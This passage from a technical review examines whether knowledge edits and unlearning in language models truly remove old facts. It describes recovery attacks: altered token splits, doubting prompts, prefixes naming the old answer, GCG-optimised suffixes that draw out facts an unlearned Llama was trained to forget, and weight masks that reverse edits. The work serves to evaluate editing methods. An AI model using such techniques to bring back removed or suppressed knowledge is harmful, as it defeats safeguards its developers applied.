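Some of the recovered answers could still be guesses. A model might infer from Danielle Darrieux's name alone that the actress spoke French, and the name is still readable when it is split oddly. The study did not test a model that had never learned these facts, so it does not show how often such clues are enough.

With MEMIT on the Real Authors facts, the splits that returned the old answer tended to have vectors *more* similar to the usual one than the splits that returned the new answer. This complicates the picture of an edit that misses neighbouring keys, because an edit that simply faded with distance from k* should produce the reverse pattern. But similarity between these vectors need not match closeness to k*. The researchers compared residual-stream vectors about a third of the way through the model, whereas the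 strength of an edit's write depends on keys inside the MLP and on the weighting by C⁻¹. They use their similarity measure only to guide the attack and draw no conclusion from it about how models store facts.

The splits apply to the whole prompt, so they also change the words after the subject, and later layers may respond differently even where the edit writes the same output. The experiment shows that some inputs still produce the old answer, but like prompt tests in general, it cannot show whether that answer comes from the edited matrix, another MLP layer or an attention head.

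An editor can close many of these routes by editing them too. In a further test on Llama 3, the researchers looked for a split that still gave the old answer, applied MEMIT to it, and repeated the process. After four rounds, the old answer returned 4% of the time, down from 32%, but the edits disturbed closely related facts 8.6 times as much as a single MEMIT edit did. Fine-tuning all the weights lowered the rate to 8%, with 5.2 times the disturbance.

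### Negated and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, changed the question but kept the standard tokens. They tested nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, making 2,000 edits for each of four datasets. One edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After the edit, "English" is the one wrong answer, but edited models often gave it.

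They also presented the new fact as a statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked whether it was true or false. The results for three of the methods on CounterFact are:

| Model and method | New answer to plain question (%) | New answer to negated question (%) | New statement judged true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
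| Llama 3 8B, PMET | 97.0 | 76.0 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 93.4 | 72.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | 86.0 | 63.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PMET | 84.4 | 66.6 | 28.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that edits rely on shortcuts, tying the new answer to the subject and largely ignoring the words in between. They edited models with the negated sentence ("is not English") and then asked the plain question. After MEMIT, Llama 3 still answered with the word from the edit in 81.5% of cases. But the effect is less general than they suggest. On the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, MEMIT's score in Llama 3 fell from 77.5% on plain questions to 6.2% on negated ones, so the model's answers there did depend on "not". Their tables also have no scores for unedited models, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from editing and how much from a general weakness with negation.

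The negation test gives almost no evidence about whether the old fact survives, because it counts new answers. Counting old answers would not help either. After an edit changes her mother tongue from French to English, "French" correctly completes a prompt ending in "is not", so even a perfectly edited model could give that answer.

The true-or-false test comes closer to showing whether the old fact survives. Its score excludes facts for which the unedited model gave neither verdict and those it called true both before and after the edit. A low score therefore means that the model mostly kept rejecting statements it had rejected before. A surviving link to French would produce this result, but a model that had lost the link might also say "false", either because it rejects unfamiliar claims by default or because the edit only taught it to complete a sentence. Testing similar statements about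 invented people would measure that default. The result shows that the edit often fails to carry over to a different form of question, but it doesn't establish whether the old fact survives.

### Questions that go through other facts

Two datasets from 2023 test whether an edit carries over to facts that depend on it. RippleEdits, by Roi Cohen and others, covers several kinds of related fact, and MQuAKE, by Zexuan Zhong and others, consists of questions that take two to four steps to answer. If an edit changes someone's citizenship, for example, the model should also change its answer about the head of state of that person's country.

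In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) tested 120 edits with RippleEdits, including 73 in each of the two multi-step tests. One edit gives the musician Prince a different sibling. The first test asks for the profession of Prince's sibling. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the second asks for the sibling of the label's founder. After ROME edits to Llama 2 7B, the model gave the new answer to 99% of direct questions but answered 20% of questions correctly in the first test and 4% in the second. For MEMIT, the figures were 98%, 18% and 3%.

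The second result follows from how the edit works. The question never mentions Prince by name, so the edited key does not arise in the usual place. If the model identifies the founder at all, it may do so only after the edited layers (layer 5 for ROME and layers 4 to 8 for MEMIT).

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, report a similar drop on 3,000 MQuAKE edits. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 61.5% on direct questions and 12.5% on multi-step ones, and AlphaEdit scored 48.7% and 9.5%. The model's small size is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the low multi-step scores, because the researchers' own method reached 49.0% on multi-step questions in the same model. Their method trains small additions to the components most important for those questions.

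Both studies count correct new answers. A failure could mean that the model followed the old association, or that it gave an unrelated answer because the edit was too narrow to affect the later steps. The scores are therefore evidence that the edits were narrow, but showing that the original facts survived would require a separate count of old answers.

In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) measure whether the old answer comes back. They edited Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, then asked a series of questions, each building on the last reply. The model still places Harry in Gryffindor, and Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts, so the questions lead back to the original school. The benchmark has 1,406 samples, with chains of up to five steps, built from facts that the models produced, with human checking. The researchers tested ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE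 on GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In a case study of AlphaEdit, more than 80% of samples still led to the original fact.

That is a serious leak for anyone who wants to hide a fact, but it is weak evidence against overwriting, because the chain does not need the edited association. Someone who had forgotten which school Harry attended could work it out in the same way. Locality tests also require an edit to preserve facts like the link from Gryffindor to Hogwarts, which has a different subject and the same original answer. An edit could therefore erase the direct link from Harry to Hogwarts completely, pass every standard test and still fail this one.

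Reversed questions such as "Which famous tower stands in Paris?" name the old answer, so they cannot test whether an edited model returns it. The reply "the Eiffel Tower" would show only that the link from Paris to the tower survives. ROME's formula gives little reason to expect that link to change, since the edit targets a different key from the one at "Paris". If the model stores the two directions separately, it could place the tower in Rome when asked about the tower and still name the tower when asked about Paris.

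### Prompts that cast doubt on the new answer

A user can also tell the model that it is wrong. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) devised two prompts for this in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. The first repeats the question with the new answer, followed by an objection that this can't be right and a request to think again. It doesn't mention the old answer. The second states the old fact, has the model apologise, and repeats the question. Because the second prompt supplies the old answer, getting that answer back would prove little.

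Cao and colleagues ran both prompts on 120 CounterFact edits. Their scores record whether the new answer holds:

| Model and method | Plain prompt (%) | Doubt, old answer not named (%) | Doubt, old answer named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100 | 36 | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 81 | 25 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 100 | 3 | 41 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 100 | 12 | 54 |

The scores do not measure how often the model gives the old answer, so low scores do not necessarily mean that the old fact has returned. The first prompt also tells the model that the correct answer is something else, so a model that follows instructions should drop the new answer regardless of what it knows. The Llama 2 results make this explanation more plausible. If the low scores reflected the old answer's influence, naming that answer should lower them further, as it did in GPT-2 XL. In Llama 2, the new answer held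 far more often when the prompt named the old one.

The outcome also depends heavily on the model, at least when edits are tested with ordinary text. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) tested edits against distracting prompts over several turns of conversation. As the turns went on, every method's score dropped sharply in Llama 2 7B, but the scores for ROME and MEMIT stayed almost steady in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

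Ma and colleagues measured how often edited models return to the original answer, which the doubt scores do not show. They held conversations with the models about facts related to the edits, and in 38% of samples the model first gave the new answer, then denied it and returned to the original one. In one example, an edit had made the biologist Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a novel by Stephen King. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model contradicted itself about who wrote the book. A reminder that Dawkins is a biologist gives a model a reason to doubt the new answer, but it does not supply King's name. Obedience could therefore explain why a model abandons Dawkins, but not why it would settle on King.

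## Attention heads that bring back the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tried to bring the old answer back by putting it before the question. In their opening example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Llama 3 8B then completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but answers Biden if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer, o*, on ordinary prompts but the old answer, o, after a suitable prefix.

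Researchers traced the returning answer to a few attention heads in the late layers and concluded that those heads contain the original knowledge. But the heads might only be copying a word from the prefix. If so, the study is not evidence against the view that editing overwrites the original fact.

### Three prefixes and seven editing methods

Each test prompt, or probe, consists of a prefix followed by the ordinary edit prompt. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the prefix would be one of these:

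- an encyclopedia text, namely a Wikipedia summary of Paris of up to three sentences
- a repetition of the word "Paris"
- a question that names the subject, the relation and the old answer, such as "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?"

Xie and colleagues started with facts that the unedited model completed correctly and obtained 1,011 probes from CounterFact and 469 from zsRE. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. Five of their seven editing methods are locate-then-edit methods (ROME, r-ROME, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit). The other two are ordinary fine-tuning and MEND, which uses a separately trained network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a small weight change.

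Their main measure is the share of probes on which the model's prediction is o. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, with efficacy taken from the edits in the encyclopedia set:

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Old answer after encyclopedia text (%) | After repetition (%) | After question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 98.3 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
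| ROME | 100 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| r-ROME | 96.6 | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 94.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

AlphaEdit passed the usual test on every edit in the encyclopedia set, yet the model gave the old answer on 72.5% of the probes.

A looser measure counts the probes on which o is more probable than o*. For Llama 3 on CounterFact, it never exceeds the main measure by more than six points. On zsRE the two can differ widely. After AlphaEdit edits to Qwen2.5 14B, o was more probable than o* on 90.9% of the encyclopedia probes, but the model answered with o on only 27.3%. Most of its replies apparently gave neither answer.

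Xie and colleagues kept only probes that had already worked, so none of these figures is a base rate. They edited each fact with ROME, ran the probes, and discarded those that did not return the old answer. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the remaining probes. The 72.5% for AlphaEdit is therefore the success rate of prefixes that had already worked against at least one of the other three editors. They report how many probes they kept but not how many they tried, so readers cannot calculate the rate for an arbitrary fact.

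Some comparisons between methods are still valid despite the filter. Many of the probes were included because ROME, MEMIT or MEND failed on them, so the filter should, if anything, favour the four methods that were not used in it. AlphaEdit and PMET nonetheless failed on the encyclopedia and repetition prefixes more often than ROME, MEMIT or MEND did.

Repetition was the most effective prefix if every fact started with one probe of each kind. On CounterFact, 484 probes survived with repetition, compared with 323 with the encyclopedia text and 204 with the question. Repeating "Paris" gives the model no information about the Eiffel Tower, so its success is a first sign that the model may be copying.

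### Following the old answer through the layers

To find out how the original answer o reappears in the output, Xie and colleagues ran models edited with ROME and MEMIT on the edit prompt, first alone and then with a prefix. They then used activation patching to copy the vector at one position from the run with the prefix into the run without it, one layer at a time, and recorded the final probabilities of o and the edited answer o*.

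Patching at the subject's last token had its effect in the early layers, where it lowered the probability of o*, but not below that of o. Patching at the final token had its effect in the late layers, where o became more probable than o*. The paper calls this the "reversal of the residual stream".

The reversal shows at which layers o arrives at the final token, but not where it came from. By the late layers, the vector at that token already holds most of what the model is about to output, so copying the vector also copies the answer.

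The result at the subject is more informative because the plain run has no prefix, and so no "Paris" for a head to copy. If the prefix had revived the old fact inside the subject's vector, patching that vector into the plain run should have made "Paris" win, but it didn't.

Logit-lens readings at the subject's last token are consistent with this. The prefix lowered the reading for the new answer, o*, for example in layers 5 to 15 of Llama 3, but the original answer, o, still ranked below o* throughout the early layers. Xie and colleagues infer that a prefix hinders the build-up of the new answer and adds little of the old one. The hindrance is consistent with ROME's formula, in which text before the subject can weaken what the edit adds.

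They next looked for the components that bring o to the final token. They applied the logit lens to the input and output vectors of each MLP and each attention layer's output matrix. o was always less probable in an MLP's output than in its input. In some late attention layers, o was far more probable in the output than in the input.

This comparison has weaknesses on both sides. An MLP output is added to the residual stream, and it can raise the score of "Paris" even if "Paris" is not prominent in the output itself. The vector entering an attention output matrix is not yet in the coordinates that the logit lens decodes, so a low reading there means little.

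The high readings in the attention outputs are harder to dismiss, and an ablation supports them. Xie and colleagues set the output of selected late attention layers (such as layer 27 in Llama 3) to zero during the prefixed run. When they patched the final token's vector into the plain run as before, o no longer overtook o*.

### Removing single heads

The next step was to find the heads responsible. Xie and colleagues read each head's contribution at the final token with the logit lens and zeroed every head that gave o a probability above 0.1. They chose this threshold as a compromise between missing important heads and including irrelevant ones. The average probabilities changed as follows:

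| Model and method | Old answer, heads intact (%) | Old answer, heads removed (%) | New answer, heads intact (%) | New answer, heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 57.2 | 35.6 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 56.9 | 37.4 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 57.8 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 57.5 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ROME | 55.7 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
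| Qwen2.5 14B, MEMIT | 55.0 | 37.3 | 13.8 | 22.2 |

The heads contribute to the old answer but don't fully account for it, since o remains more probable than o* in every row. The ablation may also understate their role because other heads can compensate for the ablated ones (the Hydra effect).

The rise in the new answer's probability is weaker evidence, because any fall in the old answer's probability has to raise that of other words. For ROME on Llama 3, the new answer would have reached about 25% if the freed probability had gone to all other words in proportion to what they already had, but it reached only 20.7%. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that in Llama 3, removing the heads mostly raised the probability of words other than the new answer. For MEMIT on Qwen2.5 7B, the new answer gained more than its proportional share.

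The heads seem to come from the original model rather than the edit. In Llama 3, Xie and colleagues examined six heads in detail after ROME edits and five after MEMIT edits, and all five MEMIT heads were among the six ROME heads. Since ROME and MEMIT don't change attention weights, the same heads existed before the edit.

### Directions inside a head

Xie and colleagues then applied singular value decomposition to these heads' output matrices, so that each head's contribution z became a sum of fixed directions:

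z = Σ λᵢuᵢ, where λᵢ = σᵢvᵢᵀx

Here x is the information the head has gathered from the positions it attends to. The directions uᵢ (the left singular vectors of the head's output matrix) depend only on the weights. The coefficients λᵢ depend on both the weights and x, and determine how much of each direction the head writes.

For each probe, the researchers left out one direction at a time and measured how far the logit-lens probability of the original answer, o, fell. They kept the 5% or 10% of directions whose removal lowered it most and decoded their sum into words. After ROME edits to Llama 3, the top 5% of directions in head 20 of layer 27 put o among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64.4% of cases and the edited answer, o*, in 4.5%. For two heads in layer 31, the figures for o and o* were 62.9% and 2.3%. For the weakest of the six heads, in layer 23, they were 6.1% and zero.

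Removing the directions while the model ran also weakened the old answer (o). For ROME on Llama 3, removing the top 5% of directions lowered o from 61.4% to 52.8% and raised the edited answer (o*) from 16.1% to 20.5%. Removing the top 10% lowered o to 48.6% and raised o* to 22.7%. Across the three models and both editors, removing the top 10% lowered o by between 8 and 13 points.

According to the study's abstract, certain heads and their directions "encapsulate the original knowledge". The decoding result can't establish this, because the procedure selects directions for their contribution to o and then checks whether they decode to o. A fair comparison would also select a set of directions for their contribution to o*.

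The number of directions is also evidence against each one storing a fact. A head in Llama 3 8B has only 128, far too few for every fact to have its own. The answer must therefore depend largely on the coefficients, and so on what the head reads from other positions. A head that copied whatever word it attended to would produce much the same results as one that retrieved "Paris" from the representation of the Eiffel Tower.

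### The copying objection

Every prefix in the study includes the original answer, o. If a model answers "Paris" after reading "Paris Paris Paris", a late attention head may have copied the word from the prompt. If so, the answer is not evidence that the old fact survives in the weights.

Language models raise the probability of words that have already appeared in the prompt, even irrelevant ones. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do* and measured it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a random word placed before a question became about ten times more probable as the answer, but its average probability was still only 0.35%. The average was higher, about 3%, when the word was the right type of answer, as when the prompt stated the colour of bananas and then asked for the colour of mangoes.

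Niu and colleagues also looked for the heads behind the effect and, for questions about capital cities, found 36 among the model's 1,024. Setting these heads to zero pushed the distracting city from an average rank of 38 among possible next tokens to about 1,290. Its rank with no distracting text was about 1,757, so zeroing the heads removed most of the effect.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where the first sentence is true but irrelevant. They found 80 heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal shifted the balance from "Tokyo" back toward "Beijing", and removing the same heads also worked across 19 kinds of relation. Removing 80 random heads did not cause this shift, even when they came from the same layers. The main results also held in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

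So at least one of the models that Xie and colleagues edited contains copying heads, as does a close relative of another. Removing such heads weakens one answer and favours the competing one, as happened in the edited models. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether the removed heads copy an answer or recall the old fact. Xie and colleagues also don't report a comparison with removing random heads, so part of the change could come from removing any heads at all.

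*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a closer precedent. Four of the five researchers who studied superficial editing also worked on this earlier paper. Jin, Cao and colleagues gave an unedited GPT-2 XL two statements, one with a country's true capital and one with a false capital, and then asked it for the capital. The model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time.

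To find the source of that answer, they blocked the final token's attention to different parts of the prompt. When the prompt contained only the false statement and the model still answered correctly, it drew the capital from the country's name. When the prompt also contained the true statement, the model copied the capital from there. If edited models do the same, a prefix that names Paris could lead the model to copy the answer instead of recalling it, even where the old fact survives. The probes of Xie and colleagues would then not show whether the model can still recall that fact.

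Their own finding that the old answer hardly builds up at the subject's last token also fits copying, because recall would normally draw on the subject vector there.

Attention heads could still recall the original answer. In the unedited models that Geva and colleagues studied, heads extracted the right attribute even though it ranked low in the subject vector, and some heads could map a subject to its answer through their own weights. In an edited model, such a head could produce "Paris" from the word "Tower".

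Copying may not be the whole explanation. In the edited models, o had an average probability of 55–58% before any heads were removed, far above the 3% that Niu and colleagues measured for a misplaced but plausible answer. The situations differ because the prefixes can repeat o or tie it to the subject, and they also appear to weaken the edit. Both differences would make a copied word more probable, but a surviving link between the tower and Paris would also raise the probability of o.

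Model size provides weak evidence that copying alone does not explain superficial editing. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied 26 models from seven families and found that entrainment by whole sentences gets weaker as models get larger. If copying were the only cause, the larger Qwen model should return to the old answer less often. With the encyclopedia prefix on CounterFact, it did so more often. From Qwen2.5 7B to 14B, the rate rose from 34.5% to 74.2% for MEMIT and from 53.6% to 72.6% for AlphaEdit, though only from 56.0% to 59.5% for ROME. The evidence is weak because it comes from two sizes of one model and from probes that had passed the filter.

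### Context heads and memory heads

An experiment can separate copying from recall only if the two produce different answers. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. The model could answer "London" only by copying from the prompt and "Warsaw" only by recalling what it had learned in training.

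The researchers calculated how much each attention head's output favoured the remembered answer over the one in the prompt. Memory heads push toward the remembered answer, and context heads (called "in-context heads" in the paper) push toward the one in the prompt. In Pythia 1.4B, multiplying the values of a single memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86% over nearly 63,000 prompts, and cut the share of remembered answers from 43% to 4%.

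In the experiments on superficial editing, o is both the remembered answer and the word in the prompt. A memory head and a context head would both make o more likely, so measuring o alone doesn't distinguish between them.

Yu and colleagues also decomposed their heads by singular values, but they decoded the directions in order of strength rather than choosing them to fit an answer. Many of the memory head's strongest directions decoded to geographical words, while the context head's did not. This is better evidence about what the weights contain, but it points to a general link with geography rather than stored facts about particular capitals.

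Attention heads don't reliably play the same role, so a ready-made list of memory heads would not solve the problem. When Yu and colleagues applied their interventions to CounterFact without retuning, remembered answers and answers from the prompt both became less common. Jin and colleagues had more success with heads they identified on capitals, which also influenced answers about languages, countries and continents. By removing context heads, they raised the average use of memory in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%.

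Later results make the division between memory heads and context heads look less sharp. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced how recall competes with copying from the prompt, and found attention positions that control the strength of each. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes 2025 experiments by Li and others in which memory and context heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Researchers therefore have to test a head with a given prefix to learn what it does after that prefix.

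One approach is to look at where the head attends. *DySCO* (2026) describes a standard test for copying, which checks whether a head attends strongly to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to produce. The literature calls heads that pass this test "retrieval heads", although they retrieve words from the prompt rather than facts from memory. If a late head in an edited model attends mostly to "Paris" in the prefix, it is probably copying. If it attends to "Tower", it may be recalling the fact, or it may be reading information about "Paris" that earlier layers moved from the prefix into the subject's vector.

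A causal test would block the final token from attending to "Paris" in the prefix and leave everything else unchanged. The prefix could still weaken the edit by changing the key at the subject, but the late heads could no longer copy the word directly. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports the reverse intervention, in which multiplying the strongest attention to the context by ten in three layers steered a model toward answering from the context rather than from memory.

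The simplest control needs no access to the model's internals. It keeps the form of the prefix and changes the answer in it, for example from Paris to Madrid. Xie and colleagues do not report such a test. For a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a prefix strong enough to dislodge the new answer, copying and recall predict different results:

| Text before the edit prompt | If the heads only copy | If the heads only recall |
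|---|---|---|
| "Paris Paris Paris" | Paris | Paris |
| "Paris Paris Paris", with the final token's attention to these words blocked | Not Paris | Paris |
| "Madrid Madrid Madrid" | Madrid | Paris |

With the Madrid prefix, the share of "Madrid" answers would measure how often copying alone can produce the answer. The share of "Paris" answers would measure how often the old answer returns without appearing in the prompt, as it does in the experiments with unusual token splits. If "Paris" were far more common after the Paris prefix than "Madrid" after the Madrid prefix, something besides copying would have to explain the difference. That could be the original fact, or only a looser association between the tower and France.

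The substitute answer should be of the same type as the old one, since a random word gains much less from being in the prompt than a plausible answer does. It should also be about as common. Yu and colleagues found that the more often a city appeared in the training text, the less readily the model copied it from the prompt, so an obscure substitute would exaggerate copying and a very famous one would understate it.

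### Unlearned models and trained suffixes

One experiment by Xie and colleagues, on unlearning rather than editing, deliberately leaves the answer out of the prompt. They took the first 50 targets from RWKU, a benchmark for removing real-world knowledge, and trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget each one by gradient ascent, which adjusts the model's weights to increase the training loss instead of reducing it.

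The researchers then collected questions that the unlearned models declined to answer, for example by saying they had no information. For each question, they used a search method called GCG to look for a suffix that would make the model give the original answer. GCG changes the suffix token by token, favouring changes that make a chosen reply more probable. After dropping the questions for which the search failed, they had 50 questions covering 26 targets.

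The answer again showed up in certain attention heads, mostly in the late layers. Xie and colleagues included heads that gave the answer's first token a logit-lens probability above 0.02, compared with a threshold of 0.1 for edits. They selected the directions inside those heads as before. Removing the top 5% lowered the model's probability for the answer from 54% to 35%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 29%.

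If a suffix brings out the answer without containing any of it, the heads cannot be copying the answer from the prompt. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of stored knowledge than the prefix tests. But the search for suffixes used the answer as its target, and the researchers do not report checking whether any suffix contained all or part of it. Even a suffix that contained none of it might push the model toward an answer it had not stored, because the search optimises for that answer.

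A control would run the same search with false answers of the same type. If GCG could make the model name a wrong birthplace as easily as the right one, the suffixes would be supplying the information. If the right answer appeared much more often, or after far fewer steps, the weights would almost certainly still contain some information about it.

Even then, the result would apply only indirectly to edited models. The unlearned models had stopped answering, and a refusal can hide knowledge that training barely changed, which would be suppression. An edited model does answer, with o* in place of o, so a suffix has to overcome a competing answer and not just a refusal. Xie and colleagues did not train suffixes against their edited models. For editing, the unlearning test suggests that late heads can bring out an answer the prompt does not name, but not that they did so after the prefixes.

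## What attention and MLP layers do after an ordinary edit

When a plain prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" contains no old answer to copy, an edited model nearly always gives the new one. If the old association is still in the weights, something must keep it from determining the output. Holmov and colleagues propose that the later attention layers do this. In their account, the edited MLP layer writes an unusually strong signal for the new answer, and later attention layers respond to it disproportionately. They argue that this response, which they call "overattention", suppresses the old fact.

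They support this account by measuring what each layer contributes to the answer and training a mask that reverses edits by zeroing some of the edited layer's weights.

### What each layer adds to the answer

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can use the logit lens to measure how much each attention or MLP output adds to a token's raw score, or logit. Holmov and colleagues made these measurements for 1,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B.

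In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edits added 4.55 to the score, 35 times the baseline of 0.13, and attention contributions rose sharply in the layers that follow. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew modestly, and the large rise came much later, first in attention at layers 19 to 21 and then in the MLPs at layers 20 to 22. MEMIT spreads its change over several layers, so no single layer stood out as ROME's did, but attention contributions rose in later layers of both models.

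The contributions of the MLP layers after the edit, by contrast, followed "broadly similar trajectories" for old and new answers. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these layers keep processing the original fact and that the edit takes effect mainly through attention.

The measurement doesn't quite support that conclusion. Similar traces for two answers mean that the later MLPs do little to separate them, not that they support the old one. A better test would compare the scores that the later MLPs give "Paris" before and after the edit. The MEMIT analysis makes a similar comparison for the edited layers. In GPT-2 XL, these layers added more to the old answer's score after the edit than before. An edit would have this effect if it added new support and left the old support in place. But a vector that favours "Rome" may well raise the scores of other European capitals too, and we can't tell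 without a control word such as "Madrid".

The Llama readings also have a problem, which is that they are far lower than those measured elsewhere. After ROME edits, the new answer's average probability was 87% in GPT-2 XL but 0.02% in Llama 3.2. The old answer's probability in the unedited Llama was lower still, at 0.0025%. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) found that the larger Llama 3 8B recalled CounterFact facts with an average probability of 49% and gave edited facts 75% to 99%, depending on the method. Model size is unlikely to explain a gap of several thousand times.

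The edits did change Llama 3.2's output, because its top prediction matched the unedited model's in only 0.5% of cases. The tiny probabilities may therefore belong to a token that the model rarely produces, perhaps the answer without its usual leading space. If so, the layer readings for Llama also describe the wrong token, and the GPT-2 XL results are more reliable.

### One mask for many edits

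Holmov and colleagues tested whether zeroing the same weights in every edited model would reverse all the edits, which should not happen if each edit depends on its own set of weights. They used a mask K, which holds a 0 or a 1 for every weight in the edited matrix Ŵ. The entrywise product Ŵ ⊙ K keeps the weights marked 1 and sets the others to zero. Masking is one of several ways to reverse an edit by changing the weights.

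Three terms guide the training of the mask:

- The restoration term is −[log P(o) − log P(o*)], which falls as the original answer gains on the new one. Training pushes it down to −3, at which point o is about 20 times as probable as o*.
- The sparsity term is the share of weights that the mask zeroes, with a target of at most 10%.
- The preservation term is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the masked model's predictions with those of the original, unedited model.

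Together they give the loss

L = β·L_KL + max(0, L_sparsity − 0.10) + max(0, L_restoration + 3)

with β = 3.26. The second and third parts vanish once the mask meets its targets, and from then on only the distance from the original model counts. While training runs, the mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust them. A cut-off, chosen separately for each model, then turns each value into a 0 or a 1, which is how a mask can end up above 10%.

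For ROME, the researchers made 3,000 separate edits covering ten relations. Each training example used its own edited matrix, but all shared the same mask. They tested the mask on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts in one batch, trained the mask on the last edited layer only, and tested it on another 1,000 facts.

| Method and model | Weights zeroed (%) | Old answer beats new, training edits (%) | Old answer beats new, unseen edits (%) | Top prediction matches unedited model, unseen edits (%) |
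|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 90 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 87 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 87 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 88 | 70 | 60 |

Without the mask, the old answer beat the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. The masks also worked, though less reliably, on 1,000 ROME edits from ten relations absent from training, where the old answer beat the new one in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama 3.2.

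For GPT-2 XL, 82% is close to a full reversal. Meng and colleagues reported in their ROME results that the unedited model gave the original answer a higher probability than the replacement on only about 78% of CounterFact records, though the two samples may not be comparable.

This test is easy to pass, however, because the old answer only has to be more probable than the new one, even if the model would output something else. In the unedited GPT-2 XL, the original answer had an average probability of 4.5%, so in many cases the model would have given a different answer even before the edit. The last column of the table counts returns to whatever the unedited model predicted, right or wrong. Neither figure is the share of edits after which the model states the original fact.

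The mask also affects perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it back down to 25.7. After one edit, the model's perplexity exceeded 21 million, and the mask reduced it to 55. But MEMIT edits to Llama 3.2 raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask worsened it further, to 12.5.

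### Does the mask recover a stored fact?

The mask's training used the original answers, so the mask could in principle have put them back. It can't have memorised the answers to the test questions, since their subjects were not in its training set. It might have learned something more general, such as a preference for answers common within the ten relations. The 77% on unseen relations makes this unlikely for GPT-2 XL, but the 59% for Llama is weaker evidence against it.

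A second worry is that removing part of an update may restore the old behaviour for trivial reasons. As the worked example with the two-by-two matrix showed, scaling an update down can restore old support that the edit had subtracted. Zeroing a weight instead discards both its original value and the edit's change to it. In that example, zeroing the edited column leaves no support for either answer at the edited key, whichever of the two edits came first. In real matrices, the support for one answer is spread over thousands of weights, so zeroing some of them could favour either answer.

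Holmov and colleagues also ran a simpler baseline experiment, which is in some ways better evidence than the mask. They ranked the weights by how much the edit had changed them and zeroed the top 30%. The old answer then scored higher than the new one on more than 90% of edits in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2. This procedure needs the original weights to calculate the changes, but it requires no training and no original answers.

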